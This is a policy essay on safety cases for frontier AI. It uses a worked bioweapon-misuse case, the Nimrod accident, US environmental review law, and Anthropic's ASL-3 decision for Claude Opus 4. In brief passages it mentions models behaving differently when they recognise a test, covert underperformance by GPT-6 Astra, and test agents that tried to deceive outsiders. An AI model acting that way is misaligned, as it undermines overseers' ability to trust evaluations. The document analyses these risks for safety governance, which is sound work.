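*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints. A frontier developer can realistically make only the second kind of claim, because users may later connect the model to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it.

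### A case for one model

Suppose a company wants to show that its new model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. It first has to define its terms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The company also has to put a number on "materially", and in this invented example it will accept at most one additional successful attack in 1,000 years.

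#### Arguing that the model can't help

The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to help. As evidence, the company might cite a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

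So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances of success.

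To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the company would need about 250 people in each group. Each person would spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, so at an assumed wage of $25 an hour, their pay alone could reach almost $2 million.

Like RAND's trial with novice hackers, this trial tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session.

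By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This study and the laboratory trial could both be right, because a model may be better at explaining a procedure than at teaching someone to carry it out. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, whether or not they had AI.

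The company could reply that a lack of practical skill would still stop a novice. But its case would then depend on that obstacle remaining, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once people combine models with tools that automate laboratory work. The inability argument is probably not good enough for a frontier model in late 2026. OpenAI already treats GPT-6 Astra as highly capable in biology.

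#### Arguing that the safeguards are strong enough

The company can instead argue that its safeguards prevent novices from getting the help. Clymer and colleagues propose a method in which specialists first write harmful requests that represent what a novice would ask. Hired testers, known as a red team, then try to make the model answer them, and the company records how long this takes. It adds the time a user would lose to each account ban. Finally, it estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that long.

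Suppose 200 novices a year make a serious attempt. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI and a 5 in 100,000 chance with the model's full help. If all of them got that help, there would be 0.008 additional successful attacks a year (200 × 4/100,000), or one every 125 years. The red team's results suggest that only 10 percent would persist long enough to get past the safeguards. That lowers the risk to one additional attack every 1,250 years, which is within the company's limit.

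The claim would fail if more than 12.5 percent got through, so the tests have to be precise enough to tell 10 percent from 12.5 percent, which is hard. The company might find it easier to improve the safeguards until only 2 percent get through. The claim would then still hold if the true share were six times the estimate.

The case also depends on several other assumptions, most of which appear in the outline by Clymer and colleagues. The costs below are rough illustrations based on pay of $100 an hour for specialists and testers.

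| Assumption | What would break it | Cost of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses a risk only by helping novices | It also helps trained biologists | A separate argument and tests with trained people |
| The test requests cover what novices would ask | The specialists overlooked an important kind of help | Five independent specialists for two weeks: $40,000 |
| The red team is at least as skilled and persistent as novices | Testers give up after two days, but some novices continue for weeks | 20 testers for eight weeks: $640,000 |
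| The estimates of novices' success are not too low | The model helps more in a laboratory than expected | A trial with 500 people: almost $2 million in pay and at least eight weeks |
| The tested safeguards match those in use | An update weakens a filter | New tests after every relevant change |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | It refuses harmful requests more often when it recognises a test | No reliable method yet |
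| The company can repair a failure within a month | A way around the safeguards spreads faster than the company can respond | Permanent monitoring and a team ready to make repairs |

The company could close most of these gaps with enough money and time, but neither can currently guarantee that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The company could rely less on the model's behaviour by adding separate filters that block harmful requests and answers. It would then need evidence that the filters work even when the model doesn't refuse.

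The case can also fail after release. If someone published a trick that defeated the safeguards for every request, all 200 novices could use it, and the risk would rise to eight times the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, so that the company can repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses the limit. Their one-month deadline is a placeholder for the time a real company would need.

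### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

Suppose the red team's results show only that between 5 and 20 percent of novices would succeed. The additional risk could then be anywhere from one attack in 2,500 years to one in 625, and nobody knows whether it exceeds the limit. The company can release the model if a regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the company has to prove that it is safe.

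A company that bears the burden of proof has a reason to pay for a better test, as it does under British workplace law. If no test can settle whether the model is safe, the company could make a narrower claim, for example that the model is safe for 500 vetted laboratories to use, and widen access as evidence accumulates.

The burden of showing that a model is safe also has little effect unless someone outside the company can refuse permission to release it. The EU Code requires companies to justify going ahead in writing, but they don't need the AI Office's approval. The House of Commons committee's proposals would let a regulator prohibit a release.

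### From early proposals to the 2026 critique

*Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), the first detailed proposal for frontier AI, described four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might eventually defer to credible AI advisers.

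Later that year, Buhl and colleagues argued that safety cases would remain useful as AI changed, because developers could choose methods to suit each system. They also expected that writing out the argument would help developers and outsiders find weaknesses in a risk assessment. The UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases in 2024 and helped develop templates for arguments about cyberattacks and control.

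In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues objected that this work had departed too far from the engineering practice it cites. In aviation, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the aircraft is retired. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Most AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests have found no unacceptable danger.

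The worked case above has this weakness because it doesn't address whether the company could have removed hazardous biology texts from the training data or chosen a design that was easier to monitor. Feakins and colleagues would include such decisions, along with controls during and after release. They add that the method's record in other industries is no reason to trust it if AI developers borrow only its name.

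Their criticism is fair, but AI developers can't fully copy aircraft engineers' methods. An engineer can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear, but nobody can yet calculate from a model's training data how much it will help a novice, so the argument that a model is safe has to rely more on testing. Their own example organises existing safety research more clearly, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

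### A tiny chance of unlimited harm

Feakins and colleagues also point out that engineers' usual way of assessing risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, doesn't work for existential risk. If the severity is infinite, even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk, and no model could pass. They propose applying the British principle that a company can stop adding precautions when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

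But this doesn't solve the problem if the harm really is infinite. The benefit of a precaution is the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability, so any reduction would have an infinite benefit, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. Keeping a model off the market might also carry a tiny chance of infinite harm, for instance if the model would have helped to stop a deadly pandemic, and then both sides of the calculation would be infinite.

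Putting a finite value on the harm makes the calculation possible but hardly more useful. At the £2.5 million a life used in the earlier chemical tank example, eight billion lives are worth £20,000 trillion. A precaution that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £20 million, but nobody can measure such a small change in risk.

A regulator could instead set a maximum probability for each type of catastrophe, as the Health and Safety Executive did for industrial accidents that kill at least 50 people, and require the developer to show that its model stays below that limit. Very small probabilities would still be difficult to estimate, but the decision would no longer depend on putting a price on the survival of humanity.

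### The aircraft that had a safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire were decades old, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have identified them.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. BAE Systems, which prepared much of the aircraft's safety case, had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fatal fire hazard was both open and unclassified. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did not read the reports carefully and later classified that hazard as "tolerable".

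Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they were looking for a document that confirmed this. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the manufacturers took four years to produce the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. He said that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed.

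Many of these faults were already known. Haddon-Cave notes that the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had criticised audits that checked paperwork instead of actual practice, and safety cases that relied on outside consultants. Long documents remain a problem offshore. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases now run to 400 to 800 pages, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

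### Can better safety cases avoid these failures?

The assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway is an extreme example of a bias that worries Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that asking researchers to write a safety case encourages them to look for reasons a model is safe. He expects the pressure to be worse at AI companies, which would probably continue even if they couldn't make a good case. He would rather they publish a risk report that collects the most important evidence on both sides, including incidents, employees' views and gaps in knowledge.

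Greenblatt accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof and that a risk report could weaken that burden. When evidence is scarce, a company might report no compelling sign of danger, which sounds like permission to proceed, whereas a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop. He suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report and let critics respond to it. This seems better than choosing between the two, because the company would still have to defend its decision and readers could see the evidence against it.

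Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces or their regulator write shorter safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. He called them "risk cases" to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. Writing the case in-house would involve people who know the system, but it wouldn't remove the bias that Greenblatt describes, because he expects it in AI companies' own researchers.

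A well-organised document can also make weak analysis look convincing. Many engineers draw safety cases as diagrams that connect each claim to its evidence, and Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams several yards long. A reader can check that every claim has a box beneath it without noticing how uncertain the contents of those boxes are. The worked case lists seven assumptions. If each independently had a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 70 percent.

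One remedy is to state how much confidence each claim deserves. The diagrams used in safety engineering allow this. Reviewers can then focus on the weakest claims, and the company can restrict the release until it has better evidence. Another remedy is to pay people to attack the argument and publish their objections with it. In the biological case, these critics might look for a harmful request that the specialists missed or argue that the testers gave up too soon.

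Independent review is also necessary, but the Nimrod case shows that having an independent adviser is not enough. A reviewer needs the expertise to understand the tests, enough time to repeat some of them, and the authority to refuse approval. Few people outside the leading AI companies have that expertise. According to DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's equipment and support organisation, the government created the Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod inquiry to regulate defence aviation independently.

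The Nimrod accident shows how a safety case can fail, but not how often. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a response to an academic critique of safety cases, Wilkinson thinks the critique gives too much attention to this one accident. He agrees, however, that there is no rigorous evidence on how well safety cases work, because it is hard to prove that a document prevented a disaster.

The most favourable figure, cited by Zotov, is an estimate that the accidents avoided in the North Sea would have cost more than twice as much as the safety case regime. But the estimate compares later accidents with the historical rate, so better technology could explain some of the improvement. The evidence is stronger for trying safety cases for AI than for relying on them alone.

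### How AI companies use them now

Google DeepMind has one of the clearest commitments to safety cases, which it added to its policy on misuse in February 2025. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, requires a safety case for any model that reaches a "critical capability level", at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. These levels cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research.

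The safety case supplements an assessment of the risk that remains after Google DeepMind has added safeguards. An internal body must find that risk acceptable before an external release. For models that reach a critical level in AI research, it must also do so before high-risk uses inside the company. Google DeepMind may update the case after release if monitoring or an incident reveals something new, and the internal body reviews any important change.

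The framework also introduced a lower tier of "tracked" capabilities, for which the company assesses the remaining risk but does not require a safety case. This saves effort and is reasonable if the company places its models in the right tier. But if its tests missed a critical capability, the company would not have to write the safety case that might have exposed the mistake.

The framework doesn't require an outsider to approve a safety case or the company to publish it. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment and its limited external accountability. A company that has to persuade only itself may still learn something from writing and reviewing a safety case.

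Anthropic's 2024 policy also included safety cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. The company now publishes risk reports under the policy it adopted in February 2026. The first was 104 pages long and covered each catastrophic risk in turn, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The commentary recommends adding a section on "risks not considered" to explain why Anthropic left out risks that other leading companies assess.

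## US environmental review: what to write when information is missing

A developer writing a safety case or risk report has to decide what to say about a serious harm that nobody can estimate. US federal agencies have faced this problem since the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) became law in 1970, and they have worked under several standards for handling it.

### The duty to write a statement

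NEPA covers projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves, such as dams, railways and power lines. If a project would significantly affect the environment, the responsible agency must write an environmental impact statement before deciding. The Federal Register (2026) lists what the statement must address, including the project's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, and a reasonable range of alternatives.

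NEPA doesn't require an agency to reach a particular decision. An agency can describe a severe harm accurately and approve the project anyway, as long as it explains why. Here NEPA resembles California's SB 53 more than it resembles the EU Code, which bars a company from going ahead until it can show that the risk is acceptable.

Most projects never need a full statement. An agency can exclude categories of action that normally do little harm, and it writes a shorter "environmental assessment" if it expects no significant effect or doesn't know whether there will be one. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that 91 percent of about 32,000 energy-related reviews ended with an exclusion. Agencies can sort projects this way because they have a record of the effects of similar ones, but AI regulators have no comparable record for frontier models.

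When opponents of a project sue, the court asks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences. It checks that the agency seriously considered the relevant information and explained its conclusions, but doesn't decide whether the project is a good idea. Courts also apply a "rule of reason", which an appeals court explained in a 1973 case about the government's programme to develop a new kind of nuclear reactor. The court held that an agency need not foresee the unforeseeable, but can't refuse to write an environmental impact statement merely because that would involve some forecasting.

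### Describing the worst case

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversees NEPA, issued regulations that bound all federal agencies. Under one of them, an agency that lacked information essential to the choice between alternatives had to obtain it unless the cost was "exorbitant". If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to obtain important information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. An agency that then went ahead had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

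Suppose an agency is considering an oil port in a bay, and nobody knows what a large spill would do to the fish there. If an affordable two-year study could settle the question, the agency has to commission it. If no study could, the agency has to describe what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo and the fishery collapsed.

Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, defended the rule as a simple one for rare but important circumstances. It applied when an agency wanted to do something that might have severe consequences and didn't know what they would be. Without such a rule, an agency could write little about a danger if it lacked information.

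A worst case has no natural limit. The agency could add a storm that spreads the oil, a second tanker, or a clean-up crew that never arrives. Each addition makes the case worse and less likely, and the rule didn't specify where to stop.

In 1983 the Council proposed guidance that would have applied the rule only to harms that reached some initial level of probability. Critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters, and the Council withdrew the proposal the next year. A threshold would also have been hard to apply, because the probability of the harm is often the information that is missing.

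### Stating what is unknown

The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) then abolished the worst-case requirement, which it thought could breed "endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to obtain essential information unless the cost was exorbitant. If they couldn't obtain it, they had to include four things in the statement:

1. the fact that the information was incomplete or unavailable
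2. why it mattered for evaluating the harm
3. a summary of the credible scientific evidence
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harm, using generally accepted theories or research methods

The new rule expressly covered low-probability catastrophes if the analysis had credible scientific support and was not pure conjecture. The summary of evidence had to include "responsible opposing views", so an agency couldn't cite only the scientists who agreed with it.

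For the oil port, the agency would now write that nobody had studied these fish, explain why this mattered, summarise what spills had done elsewhere, and give its own estimate of the damage. It would have to report the views of credible scientists who expected more damage. But it wouldn't have to describe the collapse of the fishery if no evidence suggested it would happen.

This is more useful to an official than a disaster story because it shows which parts of the conclusion rest on data. However, the Council dropped the duty to indicate a probability and only encouraged agencies to give one when the data were fairly reliable. The requirement for credible evidence can also exclude the newest hazards. Under the 1978 rule, missing information was itself a reason to analyse a disaster. After 1986, an agency still had to admit what it did not know, but it had to analyse the harm only as far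 as the evidence went, and there is little evidence about a danger nobody has studied. The Council softened this by accepting theoretical approaches, so an agency could analyse an accident that had never happened.

The Council also refused to prescribe a particular method, such as formal risk assessment, because scientific progress might soon make it obsolete. It told agencies to judge the cost of obtaining information, including delay and staff time, in light of the needs of the whole programme, and not to weigh it against the severity of the harm. Mougan and colleagues would have AI regulators weigh a test's burden against what it reveals about the risk, which requires an early estimate of that risk. The Council's approach needs no such estimate, but it could require an expensive study of a harm that turns out to be minor.

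The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept demanding worst-case analyses after 1986 (Masterman, *Worst Case Analysis*, 1989). In one case, according to HistoryLink, the government's study recommended a permit for a 16-lift ski area in Washington State without a fully developed plan to reduce the harm, which included effects on a deer herd. The Supreme Court reviewed that case in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) and unanimously held that NEPA required neither such a plan nor a worst-case analysis. The four-part duty remained in the regulations, with some changes, until 2025.

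### The end of the common rule

The Council on Environmental Quality's power to bind other agencies rested on a 1977 order by President Carter. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Council lacked this power. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025, and the Council removed all its NEPA regulations that April. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the removal without changes after the Council received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters.

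NEPA remains in force, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework for applying it. The Council offers a nonbinding template for these procedures, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*. No regulation now governs what every agency writes when information is missing, so the requirements may depend on which agency is responsible for the project.

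Under a 2023 amendment to the act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, an agency making the earlier decision about which level of review a project needs must do new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are "not unreasonable". This duty is weaker than the one in the 1986 rule, which excused an agency only from exorbitant costs. An agency could therefore skip a costly study, conclude that it knows of no significant effect, and never write the full statement, where the gap would have been more visible. Light screening tests for AI models carry the same risk of obscuring missing information.

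The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed new procedures for its own reviews in June 2026, according to the National Law Review. EPA says the reviews would cover reasonably foreseeable effects but not speculative ones. Which harms are left out would depend largely on who decides what is speculative, since a poorly understood harm can easily seem speculative.

### How long the statements became

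The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) covers 656 statements, and its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) measures how long agencies took.

| Measure | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Final statement, 2013–2018 | 447 pages | 661 pages |
| Appendices, 2013–2018 | 423 pages | 1,042 pages |
| First notice to final decision, 2010–2018 | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
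| First notice to final decision, 2021–2024 | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |

A few very long statements pull the averages up, so the median is a better guide to a typical project. Critics of NEPA tend to quote the average and its defenders the median. About 99 percent of reviews end without a full statement. These reports count pages and years but don't estimate what the statements cost.

The 1978 regulations had already set a normal limit of 150 pages for statements, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Only 7 percent of the statements from 2013 to 2018 were within 150 pages, but those page counts include material the limit doesn't cover, such as contents pages and summaries. When the Council excluded that material for 2018, the share was 19 percent.

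In 2023 Congress wrote the limits of 150 and 300 pages into the act and gave agencies two years to finish a statement. An agency can extend the deadline, and a project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new schedule if the agency misses the deadline. Zapatka and Landau found that statements have become modestly shorter since then, though 35 percent of those for energy projects still exceed 300 pages.

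The limits exclude appendices, so an agency can comply by moving its analysis into them. Zapatka and Landau did not measure appendices or the quality of the reviews, so their figures can't show whether agencies now write more concisely, analyse less, or put the same material elsewhere.

The median time from first notice to final environmental impact statement also fell, from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021 and 2.2 in 2024. Most of the drop came before Congress set the two-year deadline, so the deadline explains little of it so far.

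### Who decides how deep the analysis goes?

The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and wrote an environmental impact statement of over 3,600 pages. An appeals court still found the analysis too shallow, because the Board had not fully examined the effects of extra oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast. The court cancelled the statement and the approval of the railway.

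The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, although three justices wrote separately. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion holds that the agency decides how deep, broad, long and detailed a statement should be. Courts must accept its choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The agency should ask how useful further information would be to its decision. Even if a statement is inadequate, a court need not cancel the project unless there is reason to think a fuller analysis might have led the agency to reject it.

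This sensibly avoids pointless work, but it requires the court to guess what an analysis nobody did would have shown, and the guess is least reliable when the hazard is poorly understood.

The Court also held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if it can foresee that its own decision will lead to them. A similar rule for AI would let a developer ignore what other companies build with its model. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk to include harm that spreads through such products.

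### Disclosure or protection against lawsuits

Supporters of NEPA can point to the railway statement, which described damage to wetlands and disruption to recreation. It also forecast how many oil wells might follow, though the Board didn't have to include this. Opponents of the railway could read about these effects before construction began. The Center for Progressive Reform says environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

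Critics think agencies write much of this material to survive lawsuits. The House Natural Resources Committee (2025) reports that litigation over an impact statement takes an average of 4.2 years to resolve. Some early statements were under ten pages long, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* identifies the risk of litigation as a key reason impact statements have grown longer. The Supreme Court takes the same view in *Seven County*.

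Agencies have an incentive to write too much, because leaving out a page can lose them a lawsuit, while adding an unnecessary one does them little harm. Lawsuits can also delay a project even if its opponents eventually lose. *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* reports that environmental plaintiffs have lost all 18 NEPA cases that the Supreme Court has decided. Yet work on the Utah railway had not begun more than three years after the Board approved it.

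Both sides are probably right, because a statement can reveal real harms and still contain hundreds of pages meant for a judge. The critics have stronger evidence that statements are long than that the length is wasteful. The Council lists possible legal challenges as one influence on length, alongside the complexity of the project and the number of agencies involved, but it didn't measure any of them. None of these figures shows whether the statements improved decisions. If the critics are right that fear of the courts made statements long, statements should eventually become shorter now that *Seven County* requires judges to defer to agencies.

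### An assessment that a public agency answers for

NEPA lets the company behind a project draft the impact statement, but under the U.S. Code the agency must supervise the work, evaluate it independently and "take responsibility for the contents". The AI laws in the EU and the American states leave both the assessment and the responsibility for it with the developer.

The deference in *Seven County* shouldn't carry over to AI companies. The Court defers to agencies on the depth of their analysis because they have expertise and because Congress gave them the decision. A developer has the expertise, but it also profits from the release. Public agencies can be biased too, and one commenter on the 1986 rule suspected that they disliked worst-case analysis because it exposed the harm in their favourite programmes. But an agency that approves a private railway doesn't receive the railway's revenue.

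AI companies also have less reason to pad their reports for the courts, because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. NEPA's critics, by contrast, complain about lawsuits from project opponents. The disadvantage of SB 53's restriction is that outsiders can't use the law to make a court take a hard look at a shallow assessment.

The four-part duty from 1986 would be easier to transfer. The EU Code already comes close, since companies must state what would undermine their case for release, but SB 53 requires nothing similar. OpenAI did the first part voluntarily when it disclosed that it probably couldn't detect covert underperformance by GPT-6 Astra. A rule like the 1986 one would also require OpenAI to explain how this limitation affected each conclusion that relied on a low test score, and to report the views of credible experts who disagreed.

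Such a duty would add little work, because a company could describe an uncertainty without resolving it. But someone other than the company would have to judge what counts as credible evidence. Otherwise the company could dismiss a new danger as conjecture and leave it out of the assessment.

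## Assessing poorly understood hazards: three cases from frontier AI

Developers and testers have already dealt with hazards they couldn't measure or hadn't expected. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without being sure the model needed them. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing tried to deceive people outside the test. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

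### Claude Opus 4: a danger that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's policy in 2025 grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had to apply it to any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the policy also required ASL-3 when the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold.

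Unclear results were likely because most of Anthropic's tests could clear a model but couldn't show that it was dangerous. The company calls these "rule-out" tests. If a model misses certain targets, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability. "Rule-in" tests, which would show that a model has crossed the threshold, are much harder to run and usually need trials with people.

Anthropic did run one such trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided that the risk would be acceptable if a model multiplied the average score by 2.8 or less, and that a multiple of 5 would mean significant additional risk.

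| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score | Rough 95% range | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.5 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 1.8 to 3.6 | ASL-3 |

The ranges are rough calculations that treat the 11 to 13 points of variation Anthropic reports as the spread of scores among nine people in each group.

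On the average alone, Opus 4 was within the limit. Anthropic nevertheless judged 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule the danger out, and the ranges suggest that this was right. The true multiple for Opus 4 could easily have been above 2.8, while the range for Sonnet 4 ends below it. A safety margin like the one the EU Code later required, set to cover these ranges, would have produced both of Anthropic's decisions. (The Sonnet 4 group used an early and probably weaker version of the model, so its margin should have been a little wider.)

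Other evidence was mixed. Every participant made critical errors, but Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and noted substantially greater risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also reports that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

These results were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing its previous model, Anthropic had already planned to give the next one the stricter safeguards, even if it hadn't determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them early. It called the measure provisional and said it might lift the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

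#### What a proportionate assessment would have added

Ho and Berg reviewed the evidence a few weeks later in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025). They found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, mainly because the tests showed so little either way. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in acting.

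They also noticed that the upper threshold may have been impossible to reach. Five times the internet-only score of 25 percent is 125 percent, and Anthropic's alternative criterion, a rise of 80 points, would have required 105 percent. Unless the scale went above 100 percent, the trial could never have shown that Opus 4 posed a significant additional risk by Anthropic's own standard, a flaw that could have been corrected at no expense.

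A larger trial would have been affordable too. Anthropic would have needed roughly 120 people in each group for a result of 2.53 to rule out 2.8. Paying both groups $100 an hour for two days would have cost about $400,000. But the trial measured written plans, which Anthropic acknowledged were a much weaker guide to the real world than a test that includes laboratory skills and access to materials. A more precise result might not have changed the decision.

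The assessment also had a gap on chemical weapons, which the ASL-3 threshold covers. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. Its new filters at first covered only biological weapons. A few cheap chemical tests might have improved the assessment more than adding another hundred participants to the biology trial.

Staged access helped because it let Anthropic release the model without first settling how dangerous it was. The company applied the filters to ordinary users and exempted vetted organisations from some of them, with continued monitoring.

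Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of a fuller internal document, and the company also withheld its specific attack scenarios to avoid encouraging misuse. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is necessary, but object that companies also leave out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

The main argument for acting without proof is that proof may come too late. Anthropic (2026) writes that it supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk. The results were ambiguous and, as with RAND's trial of novice hackers, newer models had overtaken the ones tested. A company that waited for a clear result might never act on a model while people were still using it.

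Acting early can also be cheap compared with the harm. Suppose a set of filters costs $50 million a year and would cut the risk of a $100 billion disaster by 90 percent. The filters are worth buying if the yearly chance of the disaster without them is above 1 in 1,800. A company that can't tell whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 should buy them in either case, so it doesn't need a better test to decide.

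Critics can object that this reasoning would justify any restriction, since no test can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm. The same figures provide a partial answer. If keeping the model off the market cost $5 billion a year and removed the whole risk, it would be worth doing only if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 20. Both 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are far below that. A company or regulator that cannot rule out a danger can justify a cheap and reversible precaution, but it needs better evidence for an expensive one.

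Precautions also affect people who mean no harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its filters interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Limiting a model to selected partners also has a drawback. Before the public release, about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's strongest cyber capabilities, and Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that this was too few to make much difference to defenders.

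The other objection is that the principle rewards shallow testing. Suppose a company can reuse its last model's filters on the next one for almost nothing. It can run one weak test, announce that it can't rule out a danger, switch on the filters and look responsible. A thorough trial would cost more and probably wouldn't change what the company does.

This is a problem even if the filters work, because nobody learns how dangerous the model is. Anthropic hoped that reaching a capability threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that it could make only a weak case for wider action because it was uncertain itself.

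The principle encourages shallow testing when precautions are cheap, but it encourages deeper testing, as British workplace law does, when a precaution costs more than a good test.

Anthropic doesn't fit the objection well. Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests for Anthropic's Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and no published ones from four other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with a trial on human participants, although Ho and Berg mention one that Meta ran for its earlier Llama 3 model. But one careful company doesn't prove that the rule encourages care. Anthropic may have tested more because its staff were more worried.

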